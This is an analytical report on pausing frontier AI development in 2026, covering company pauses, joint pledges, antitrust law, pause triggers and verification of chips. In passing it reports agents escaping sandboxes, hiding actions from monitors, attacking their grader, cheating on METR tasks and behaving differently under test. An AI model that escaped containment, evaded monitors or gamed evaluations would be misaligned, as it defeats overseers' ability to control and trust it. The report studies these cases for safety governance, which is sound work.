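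OpenAI used those 11 days to strengthen the isolation of its training environments, partly by taking them offline, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains. It then had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and passed messages between tasks that OpenAI had tried to keep separate. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. OpenAI says it fixed what they found before it restarted. Amodei had objected that nobody could have used the time the 2023 letter asked for, but OpenAI could use this time because it knew what it was trying to fix.

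However, OpenAI set the test, ran it and judged the result. It concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and it relies on the monitors working. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published a separate review from earlier in the year, in which they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

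### Anthropic's pauses

Much less is known about Anthropic's summer pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting where a model attempts tasks, such as a computer system it has to repair or attack, so a developer can withdraw the dangerous ones and keep training in the rest. A month before the post, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic decided which environments were too risky and when to bring them back, and an outsider would have needed access to its training systems to verify the pause.

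Amodei says nothing had gone wrong before the November delay. Anthropic raised the security and alignment standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and gave itself more time to meet them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, and has built restricted computing clusters that should make its model weights harder to steal. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

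Smaller research projects are continuing, and on 9 November, as the original start date for pretraining passed, Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It postponed the general release of some other advanced models, though, and limited the internal use of one during testing. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

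Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. This is right, but the same post gives a reason to believe that the schedule did move. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also came before November, so Anthropic didn't invent the delay afterwards to excuse a missed date. But outsiders still can't check how long the delay really is, or whether the company would otherwise have been ready on time.

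It is also hard to tell how much the delay hurt the company. The shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced it, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. Holding back a finished model may have hurt more, though that only delayed a release. Anthropic kept Mythos from customers from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

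Each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it to develop more capable models, to give researchers time to examine it. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt, and that Amodei's essay describes no log of which jobs used the new model and no one assigned to check. Amodei does say that an evaluator could judge whether research is exempt.

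The rule will probably slow research very little, even if Anthropic follows it perfectly. It covers only the new model, so researchers can keep using the previous one. They lose two weeks of the new model's advantage over the old one, which is small unless each new model is a large jump. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit, which seems a fair description.

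### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

These pauses were more voluntary than they would have been a year earlier. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Semafor reported at the time that under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

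Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced systems. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, this is the case where one company stops alone and gets 0 while its rival gets 10.

That reasoning depends on the game, however. In the assurance version, a rival that was certain Anthropic would stop would do better by stopping too, since it would get 6 instead of the 5 it would get by going ahead alone. An unconditional pledge can therefore remove the doubt that keeps both sides racing, at least when there is only one rival. Anthropic gave up that possible benefit to avoid being the only one to stop.

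A pledge to pause if rivals do is about as credible as the means of checking whether they have paused. Suppose two developers each promise to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither can get ahead in secret. They get 6 each if both stop and 2 each if both continue, so both will stop. If they can't see, a developer in the prisoner's dilemma does best by promising to stop and secretly continuing, just as it would have continued without a promise. In June, Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer to pause if others did "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals would always refuse.

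The condition about a lead may also seldom hold, because the American companies are so close together. The company claiming the lead would itself judge whether it was significant. A company that wants to be able to stop would first have to pull ahead, which pushes the others to go faster. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this is a bad trade as long as Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

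The old promise gave little assurance either, if Anthropic could drop it by publishing a new version of its own policy. Since February, Anthropic has done more than its new policy requires, because the November delay did not depend on rivals stopping. These policies are therefore a poor guide to what a company will do, since it may do less or more than its policy says. A rival government deciding whether to stop its own programme would want a firmer assurance.

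### What the companies have promised together

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of frontier companies, is the most widely signed of the joint statements. It is evidence that many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown want the option to exist, but the signatories did not promise to slow anything themselves and can't commit their employers.

In September the chief executives endorsed a slower pace. Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access like an employee's. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump as obstacles to going further. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's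 second essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to commit to the same. Tech Trenches notes that they specified no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

The White House accord is more specific but concerns a different subject. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September, along with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, and the White House was considering making the framework binding.

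On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates, which Reuters lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

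These dates make the accord easier to check than the companies' other joint promises. By February, anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, which they will write themselves. The accord doesn't require any company to slow or stop, even if an auditor finds something alarming. Since it is voluntary, a company that missed a deadline would be embarrassed and might have a worse relationship with the White House.

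On 4 September, after the Hugging Face attack, state legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading AI companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. The companies would negotiate it jointly and independent third parties would verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three legislators had written AI safety laws in their own states. They said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that the pact would not replace laws.

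The framework would also include a standard for reporting "misalignment incidents", cases in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, according to *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026). Mills adds that state governments currently lack the authority to impose such a pact. The proposal includes verification, which the accord mostly leaves to auditors chosen by the companies, but it leaves the companies to work out what would start and end a slowdown. It also calls for competitors to agree on how fast they develop their products, which American law makes difficult.

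### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements among competitors as illegal whatever the reason for them, including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply a more lenient test, the rule of reason, and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

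Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, in which case a good motive would probably not make it legal. The closest precedent is a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected that defence. An AI company that defended a pacing agreement by saying competition was making its products unsafe would be making much the same argument.

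The wording and structure of an agreement can greatly change how a court would view it. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research "while independently determining our development timelines". Only the first is a pause, and it carries more legal risk.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar line. Competitors can probably share technical information about threats, model vulnerabilities, incidents and defences, because the two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause problems. Joint safety testing can also be lawful. Discussing release dates, training spending, capabilities or the pace of research is much riskier. Each company may slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and companies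 may jointly ask the government for regulation.

Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same carries some antitrust risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has sometimes pursued companies for inviting a competitor to collude, even when the competitor never accepted. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, over its chief executive's remarks about prices on a call with investors. Nobody has tested whether the FTC would treat a promise about AI safety this way, and such a case would be unpopular after an accident, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk.

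Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and wrote that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing were "legally challenging". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety, and said they had already been working together for several weeks, The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. The two companies disagree less than it sounds, because Lehane was talking about safety conversations, which the law mostly allows already, whereas an agreement on pace might need an exemption.

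Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time made "all of my alarm bells go off", because new rules would keep challengers out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. The subtitle of Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calls the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown among the leaders would also protect their market position. But a slowdown could still improve safety, and a good exemption could require the companies to show that they had stopped.

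Most antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the engineers' case allows agencies to weigh safety benefits against lost competition.

The government could support a joint slowdown in several ways, with different degrees of protection for the companies. The weakest is guidance, or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". A favourable letter would give companies real reassurance about federal prosecution, but it would not bind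 state enforcers or private parties, who can sue for three times their losses. A court might still find the letter persuasive.

The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act goes somewhat further for joint research. It guarantees the more lenient test and limits the damages that registered ventures might owe. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. The act also fits a pause badly, because it protects companies that do research together, and a pause is an agreement not to do research.

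Only Congress could grant a full antitrust exemption, and an agency can't create one by reinterpreting the law. But Congress could also require the slowdown directly. Companies would then not need to agree on a limit with their competitors, which would remove most of the antitrust problem. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this route for a different reason, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not protect the public without regulation.

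The three legislators' framework does not have this kind of backing. A state can shield private coordination from federal antitrust law only if it has a clear policy of allowing the coordination and its officials actively supervise it. A public call from three lawmakers meets neither condition. Companies that accepted the invitation could probably agree on how to report incidents and share the lessons, but they would need federal help before they could safely agree on the pace of development.

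## What should start a pause?

OpenAI stopped training after an attack it had not foreseen, and Anthropic postponed pretraining because it had raised its own standards. Neither company was following a rule that a rival could have read in advance. The parties to an agreement would have to write down the condition for a pause before they knew who would meet it first, and they would need a way to tell when someone had met it.

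There are six main candidates: an amount of training compute, a measured dangerous capability, a measured degree of automation in AI research, a serious incident, the lack of required safeguards, and a date. Any of them can start a pause when there is no danger, or fail to start one when there is. Suppose a needless pause costs K, carrying on in the face of a real danger costs L, and the chance that the danger is real is q. Pausing is the better bet when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × K, which rearranges to:

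q > K / (K + L)

If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the parties should stop once they think the danger is 10% likely. If the trigger only sets off a round of safety tests, a false alarm does much less harm. If missing the danger is then 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they should order the tests at 1%. The same agreement can therefore have a low threshold for a mild response and a higher one for a full stop.

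In a multilateral pause, K includes more than lost revenue and delayed benefits. Cooperation in Gan's model lasts only a limited number of months, so a pause that starts too early may use them up before the dangerous systems arrive. A government that has paused once unnecessarily will also probably be harder to persuade to pause again.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. The developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the electricity they draw. A pause triggered by compute can therefore start before the dangerous model exists.

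Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a compute threshold that would trigger only tests. An outside body would examine each model above the threshold for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that failed. A false alarm would only put the developer through a round of tests. If the threshold triggered a pause instead, it would stop every training run above it, including runs for models that would have been no more dangerous than those already on sale.

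Compute thresholds also go out of date. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that thresholds can become outdated quickly and that a regulator may find it hard to update them. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. Two years after the parties set the limit, a run just under it would produce a model that would originally have needed almost four times as much compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a system's abilities now come partly from the software around the model and the compute used to run it, and a limit on training compute covers neither.

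A developer can stay just below a limit on training compute that triggers a pause. If the rule counts only pretraining, the developer can stop pretraining at 95% of the limit and then use its chips for reinforcement learning. Counting both would close that gap, but the developer could still let a smaller model work longer on each problem.

Anthropic's recent progress suggests that compute is a poor guide to acceleration. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. The change would not have set off a trigger based on training compute.

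Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of particular models. A pause agreement could also cover companies based on their size, and use some other measure to decide when they must pause.

### A dangerous capability

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that most frontier developers' safety policies already describe dangerous levels of capability, which the company compares with its test results. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one example in detail, the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The company, a nonprofit such as METR or a government centre could run the tests.

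Capability is a more direct measure of danger than compute, but a capability trigger takes effect later because testers need a model to test. The delay depends on how often they test. An early version of Anthropic's scaling policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months. A model could cross a threshold between tests and keep improving for weeks before anyone noticed.

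The result can also depend on the scoring. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in tasks to pass them instead of doing the work. METR put the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

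Suppose an agreement required a pause when any model reached 40 hours, and that horizons double every four months, which is roughly their recent pace:

| Horizon | Does the trigger fire? | When horizons pass 40 hours on this trend |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | No | About seven months after the test |
| About 71 hours | Yes | About three months before the test |
| Over 270 hours | Yes | At least 11 months before the test |

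The choice of scoring rule moves the start of the pause by about a year and a half.

Counting a cheated task as a failure gives the lowest figure, and counting it as a success gives the highest. Counting it as a failure seems natural if the parties want to catch models that can do long pieces of real work, but it lowers a model's score for cheating even on tasks the model could have done honestly. A developer could then stay under 40 hours by not fixing the cheating. Counting it as a success could let a badly written test start an unwarranted pause.

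The parties could agree beforehand to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if any reasonable scoring rule puts it over. This would produce more false alarms, but it would also give developers a reason to stop their models from cheating. I expect this approach would suit a mild response better than a full halt.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Measuring a 40-hour horizon requires tasks that take a skilled person a week or more, and such tasks are expensive to write and time. The update covers public models, but a trigger would matter most for models that companies keep in-house.

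Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to PulseAugur, an automated news digest, METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 included the concern that such recognition could weaken the alignment tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, and one that holds back its abilities will stay below the threshold. The concern doesn't show how much any score has changed. More direct evidence that models react to grading comes from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which tried to compromise the system grading them.

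A developer can get a low score even if the model doesn't deceive its testers. The developer can test with poor prompts, few attempts or no tools, or stop training just short of the threshold and start on another model. Outside testers with enough access could catch the weak testing, but stopping short might be legal. A false alarm would occur if a model scored high enough to trigger a pause but couldn't do the harm in practice, and the parties would lose however many months they took to establish that.

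### The automation of AI research

Since recursive self-improvement is the main worry, the most direct trigger would be the amount of AI research that AI does. But only the developers have the data, and they measure different things:

| What is measured | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
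| Ability to do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, under human direction | Reached, as announced in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| How much faster Anthropic's staff say they work with its best internal model | About 12 times, in October 2026 | Informal staff polls |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores, compared with the earlier trend | About 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

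A trigger set at "AI leads half of the research" could be applied at Anthropic but not at OpenAI, which has published a milestone rather than the share of its research that AI leads. The staff polls are the weakest evidence. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and that an experiment that is quicker to set up can still have to wait for a training run.

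People can draw different conclusions from the same figure. Favaro and Clark reported the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer but warned that it overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the same figure implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Neither number measures how fast the company's models are improving, which also depends on compute and the choice of experiments.

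Anthropic's scaling policy already has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, so the company's experience in 2026 is a good guide to how such a trigger might work. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and said that the public report understated the acceleration.

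In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that, from her reading of the policy and the assessment, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

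METR published that opinion 16 weeks after the date it concerned. According to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models in the meantime, so a pause that depended on this kind of review would have started at least two models late.

A trigger set at twice the earlier pace would also need a rule for uncertainty. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The trigger would not fire if it used the best estimate, but it would already have fired if it used the top of the range. If it used the bottom, the pace would have to rise a good deal further before it fired. Changing the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

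The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which may make the later rise look bigger. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump, but the unreleased ones make a lasting acceleration look more likely. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, so parties that preferred the fourth could have said nothing had changed.

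Outsiders would struggle to settle such an argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. McCandlish said that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. He may be right, since a trigger that required developers to publish how they had sped up would spread the methods it was meant to restrain. But a rival government could hardly stop its own programme, or accept that the threshold had not been reached, without seeing the evidence.

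The data may be poor even if no one intends to mislead. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and criticised its staff survey for a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence. Under an agreement, a developer could exploit the same weaknesses by choosing whom to survey, or by keeping a person nominally in charge of work that the models lead.

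METR also said that the February argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. This is a good reason not to set the trigger at full automation, when the parties might have very little time left to act. A trigger set at twice the old pace of research would start the pause while people still do the most important work. It would also be more likely to cause a false alarm, since the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks and never lead to a closed loop.

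### Incidents, missing safeguards and dates

A serious incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, could trigger a pause, and the public would understand it more easily than a benchmark score. Either the developer or the victim may report it. This trigger fires only after something has gone wrong, but that may still come before a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 persuaded OpenAI to stop work that no threshold had stopped.

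If reported incidents can start a pause, companies have a reason not to look for them. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents a year, and one detects nine while the other detects one. If three reported incidents start a pause, only the careful developer has to stop. If the pause covers everyone, its rivals have to stop too, and they will resent it for reporting. The agreement could reduce the problem by requiring the same monitoring everywhere and treating concealment as a worse breach than the incident itself. It would also have to define "serious". Otherwise a company could describe a model's breakout as a misconfigured test, or a false alarm over a bug that one company could fix in a week could stop the whole field.

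A trigger based on missing safeguards depends on both what a model can do and whether its protections are good enough. Under what the Carnegie Endowment calls an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place or delay. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what protections they would need if it did. The developer can also avoid the pause by doing the safety work early, which makes this the only trigger of the six that directly rewards preparation. A false alarm does relatively little harm, because work can continue once the safeguards are in place, even if they turn out to be unnecessary.

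The weakness is in judging the safeguards, because a developer that can't stay below the capability threshold can instead declare its protections adequate. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, admits that companies' commitments of this kind are often vague and thinly justified, but defends them as early versions that companies can try out and improve. That defence is sensible for a company policy, but under a treaty each party needs to know that the other can't revise its side alone.

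This kind of trigger also stops developers one at a time. If an American company has weak security and a Chinese company has strong security, the rule stops only the American company, even if that company is behind. An agreement could make one developer's failure stop everyone, but that would give a trailing developer with poor safeguards a way to halt the leader.

Starting a pause on a fixed date requires no measurement. The 2023 letter came close to this by asking for an immediate stop whatever the models could do. A developer can't avoid a date by staying just below a threshold, but it can rush to finish its biggest run beforehand and improve that model during the pause, if reinforcement learning is still allowed. The risk of a false alarm is high because the date is unrelated to the danger. A date may work better as a backstop. The parties could agree that a pause begins on 1 June unless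 they have settled on a test and a scoring rule by then, which would give the governments least keen on pausing the most reason to reach agreement.

### The two triggers in Amodei's outline

Amodei's outline for legislation includes two triggers, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language article, gives the fullest account. The first trigger is a waiting period. Once a developer had a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

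A jump in capability starts the wait, whether or not anyone has shown that the new model is dangerous. But someone has to decide what "much more capable" means. Suppose it means 20% better on some agreed score. A developer could train three models, each 15% better than the one before, and end up 52% ahead without ever waiting. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare each new model with the last one that had gone through a waiting period. The second of the three models would then start a wait, because it would be 32% better than that earlier model.

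The second trigger combines a capability with missing safeguards. According to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, the authorities could halt the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without adequate safety and security for that level. Amodei prefers this to limits on compute. He wants a qualified agency to set the levels and does not propose any values himself. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, so the regulator could act before release.

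In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment, and said more aggressive rules might be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. The November outline extends that power to block to training and use inside the company. This is a bigger change than it may look, because those are the stages that matter for recursive self-improvement.

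Without specified values, though, nobody can say whether today's models would meet the condition. The agency would have to choose the baseline and decide between 11.3 hours and 270. Amodei welcomed a measure that OpenAI has proposed as a step towards a common one. A common measure would help, but most of the disputes above were between people using the same measure.

Amodei, who believes it is possible to build AI safely, also says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Outsiders can't observe a company's beliefs, so a rival could not rely on this.

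Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* think the outline would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Democratic Representative Greg Casar of Texas has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Such a ban would need no trigger because it would apply from the day it became law, but it would still need a test for superintelligence, and developers would have the same reasons to stay just below the threshold.

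### A one-off trigger or a standing speed limit?

Unlike the other triggers, the waiting period applies again with every big advance. It limits how fast developers can progress, and they would face it routinely instead of once in an emergency.

As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, developers lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. If the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs w × (1 − 1/r) days of progress:

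| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

These speeds are illustrative, but a developer always gives up the most by waiting when the jump is large, which is when people most need time to examine the new model. The wait also limits how quickly models can follow one another if each builds the next. A developer could start at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 under the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. If automated research could otherwise produce a new generation every week or two, the longer waits would greatly slow development. At present, they would slow a company by a few weeks per generation.

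A speed limit has other advantages over a one-off trigger. Nobody has to announce that the danger has arrived, which is hard for a government to admit about its own companies. An unnecessary wait would last only weeks. The parties would also get regular practice at checking one another, whereas a one-off trigger would first be used in an emergency, with no precedent for interpreting the evidence.

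But a speed limit only delays new models. If a new model turned out to be deceiving its developers, 90 days might not be enough to find out why, and the agency would have to extend the wait. If it kept extending the wait, it would be running a pause, and its reasons for each extension would be the trigger. The parties would again be arguing about capabilities and safeguards, but the new model would already be restricted, which is better than arguing while the developer uses it.

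Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level, which falls between the two designs. A pacing rule might forbid models above some level before 2029, however good their safeguards. It would give more time than a 90-day wait, but the parties would have to choose both a level and a date, and a developer could work right up to the level and be ready to cross it as soon as the ban ended.

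The choice also affects the incentive to cheat. A country that secretly continued during a full pause would gain ground for as long as the pause lasted. If a new model doubled research speed, a developer that secretly ignored a 60-day wait would gain 30 days per generation, or about four months after four generations. That gain is smaller at first, so by the earlier formula a lower chance of detection would deter it. But the cheating would be much harder to detect, because the developer would only have to give its researchers the new model early, without a large new training run.

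## What exactly would stop, and how could others check?

How easily others can check a pause depends on what it stops. A developer that broke a ban on pretraining would have to keep an enormous data centre busy for months, which is much harder to hide than breaking a waiting period.

### What each rule would leave running

| What stops | How models could still improve | What others would have to check |
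|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining runs | Reinforcement learning on existing models | Whether any large group of chips is training a model |
| Reinforcement learning | Better software around the model, and more compute spent on each answer | Many smaller training jobs |
| Research on algorithms | Better training data, and bigger runs with known methods | What researchers, and the AI systems that help them, are working on |
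| Use of the best models for AI research | Research by people and older models | What employees ask the models to do |
| Production of chips that can train models | Training on chips that already exist | Chip factories and sales |

A ban on large pretraining runs is the easiest to check because the runs use so many chips for so long. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. But a serious pause would probably also have to cover post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.

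In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, suggest that inspectors could measure how much post-training improves a model and allow it only for approved purposes. These include safety, medicine and formally verified code, meaning programs that come with a mathematical proof that they work. A model that got better at writing such programs would probably also get better at other programming, and therefore at AI research, so it is hard to list only harmless subjects.

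A rule that restricts only chips leaves a gap, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore restricts both chips and research on algorithms. Companies could also save up their discoveries and use them all when the pause ended.

The use of existing models is even harder to police. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if developers have already trained dangerous systems, limits on training become less relevant and the rules have to focus on inference. An inspector would then have to distinguish a model that is fixing a customer's website from one that is fixing code for training AI. A rule that covered only employees wouldn't be enough, since a customer could use the company's public model for AI research.

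A pause on training would also free up many chips. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as a stopgap, that governments could require companies to spend all their compute on inference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this with a pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research. The all-inference rule is easier to check, because any training is a violation. But safety researchers often need to train models, and a pause is meant to help them. If the rules allow training for safety research, inspectors have to judge whether a particular job is making a model safer or only more capable.

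Companies could probably afford either version for a while. They would keep serving customers with existing models, and an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't check what chips are doing until they know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, divide the work into monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding undeclared sites. They think governments already have the technical means for the first two. If inspectors had doubts about a site, they could cut its power, and if chips went missing on the way from a factory, governments could halt production. They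 expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first.

At declared sites, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this could start immediately if the host country let the inspectors in. For future chips, servers around the world could instead estimate each chip's location by timing its replies, but manufacturers would first have to make the chips harder to tamper with.

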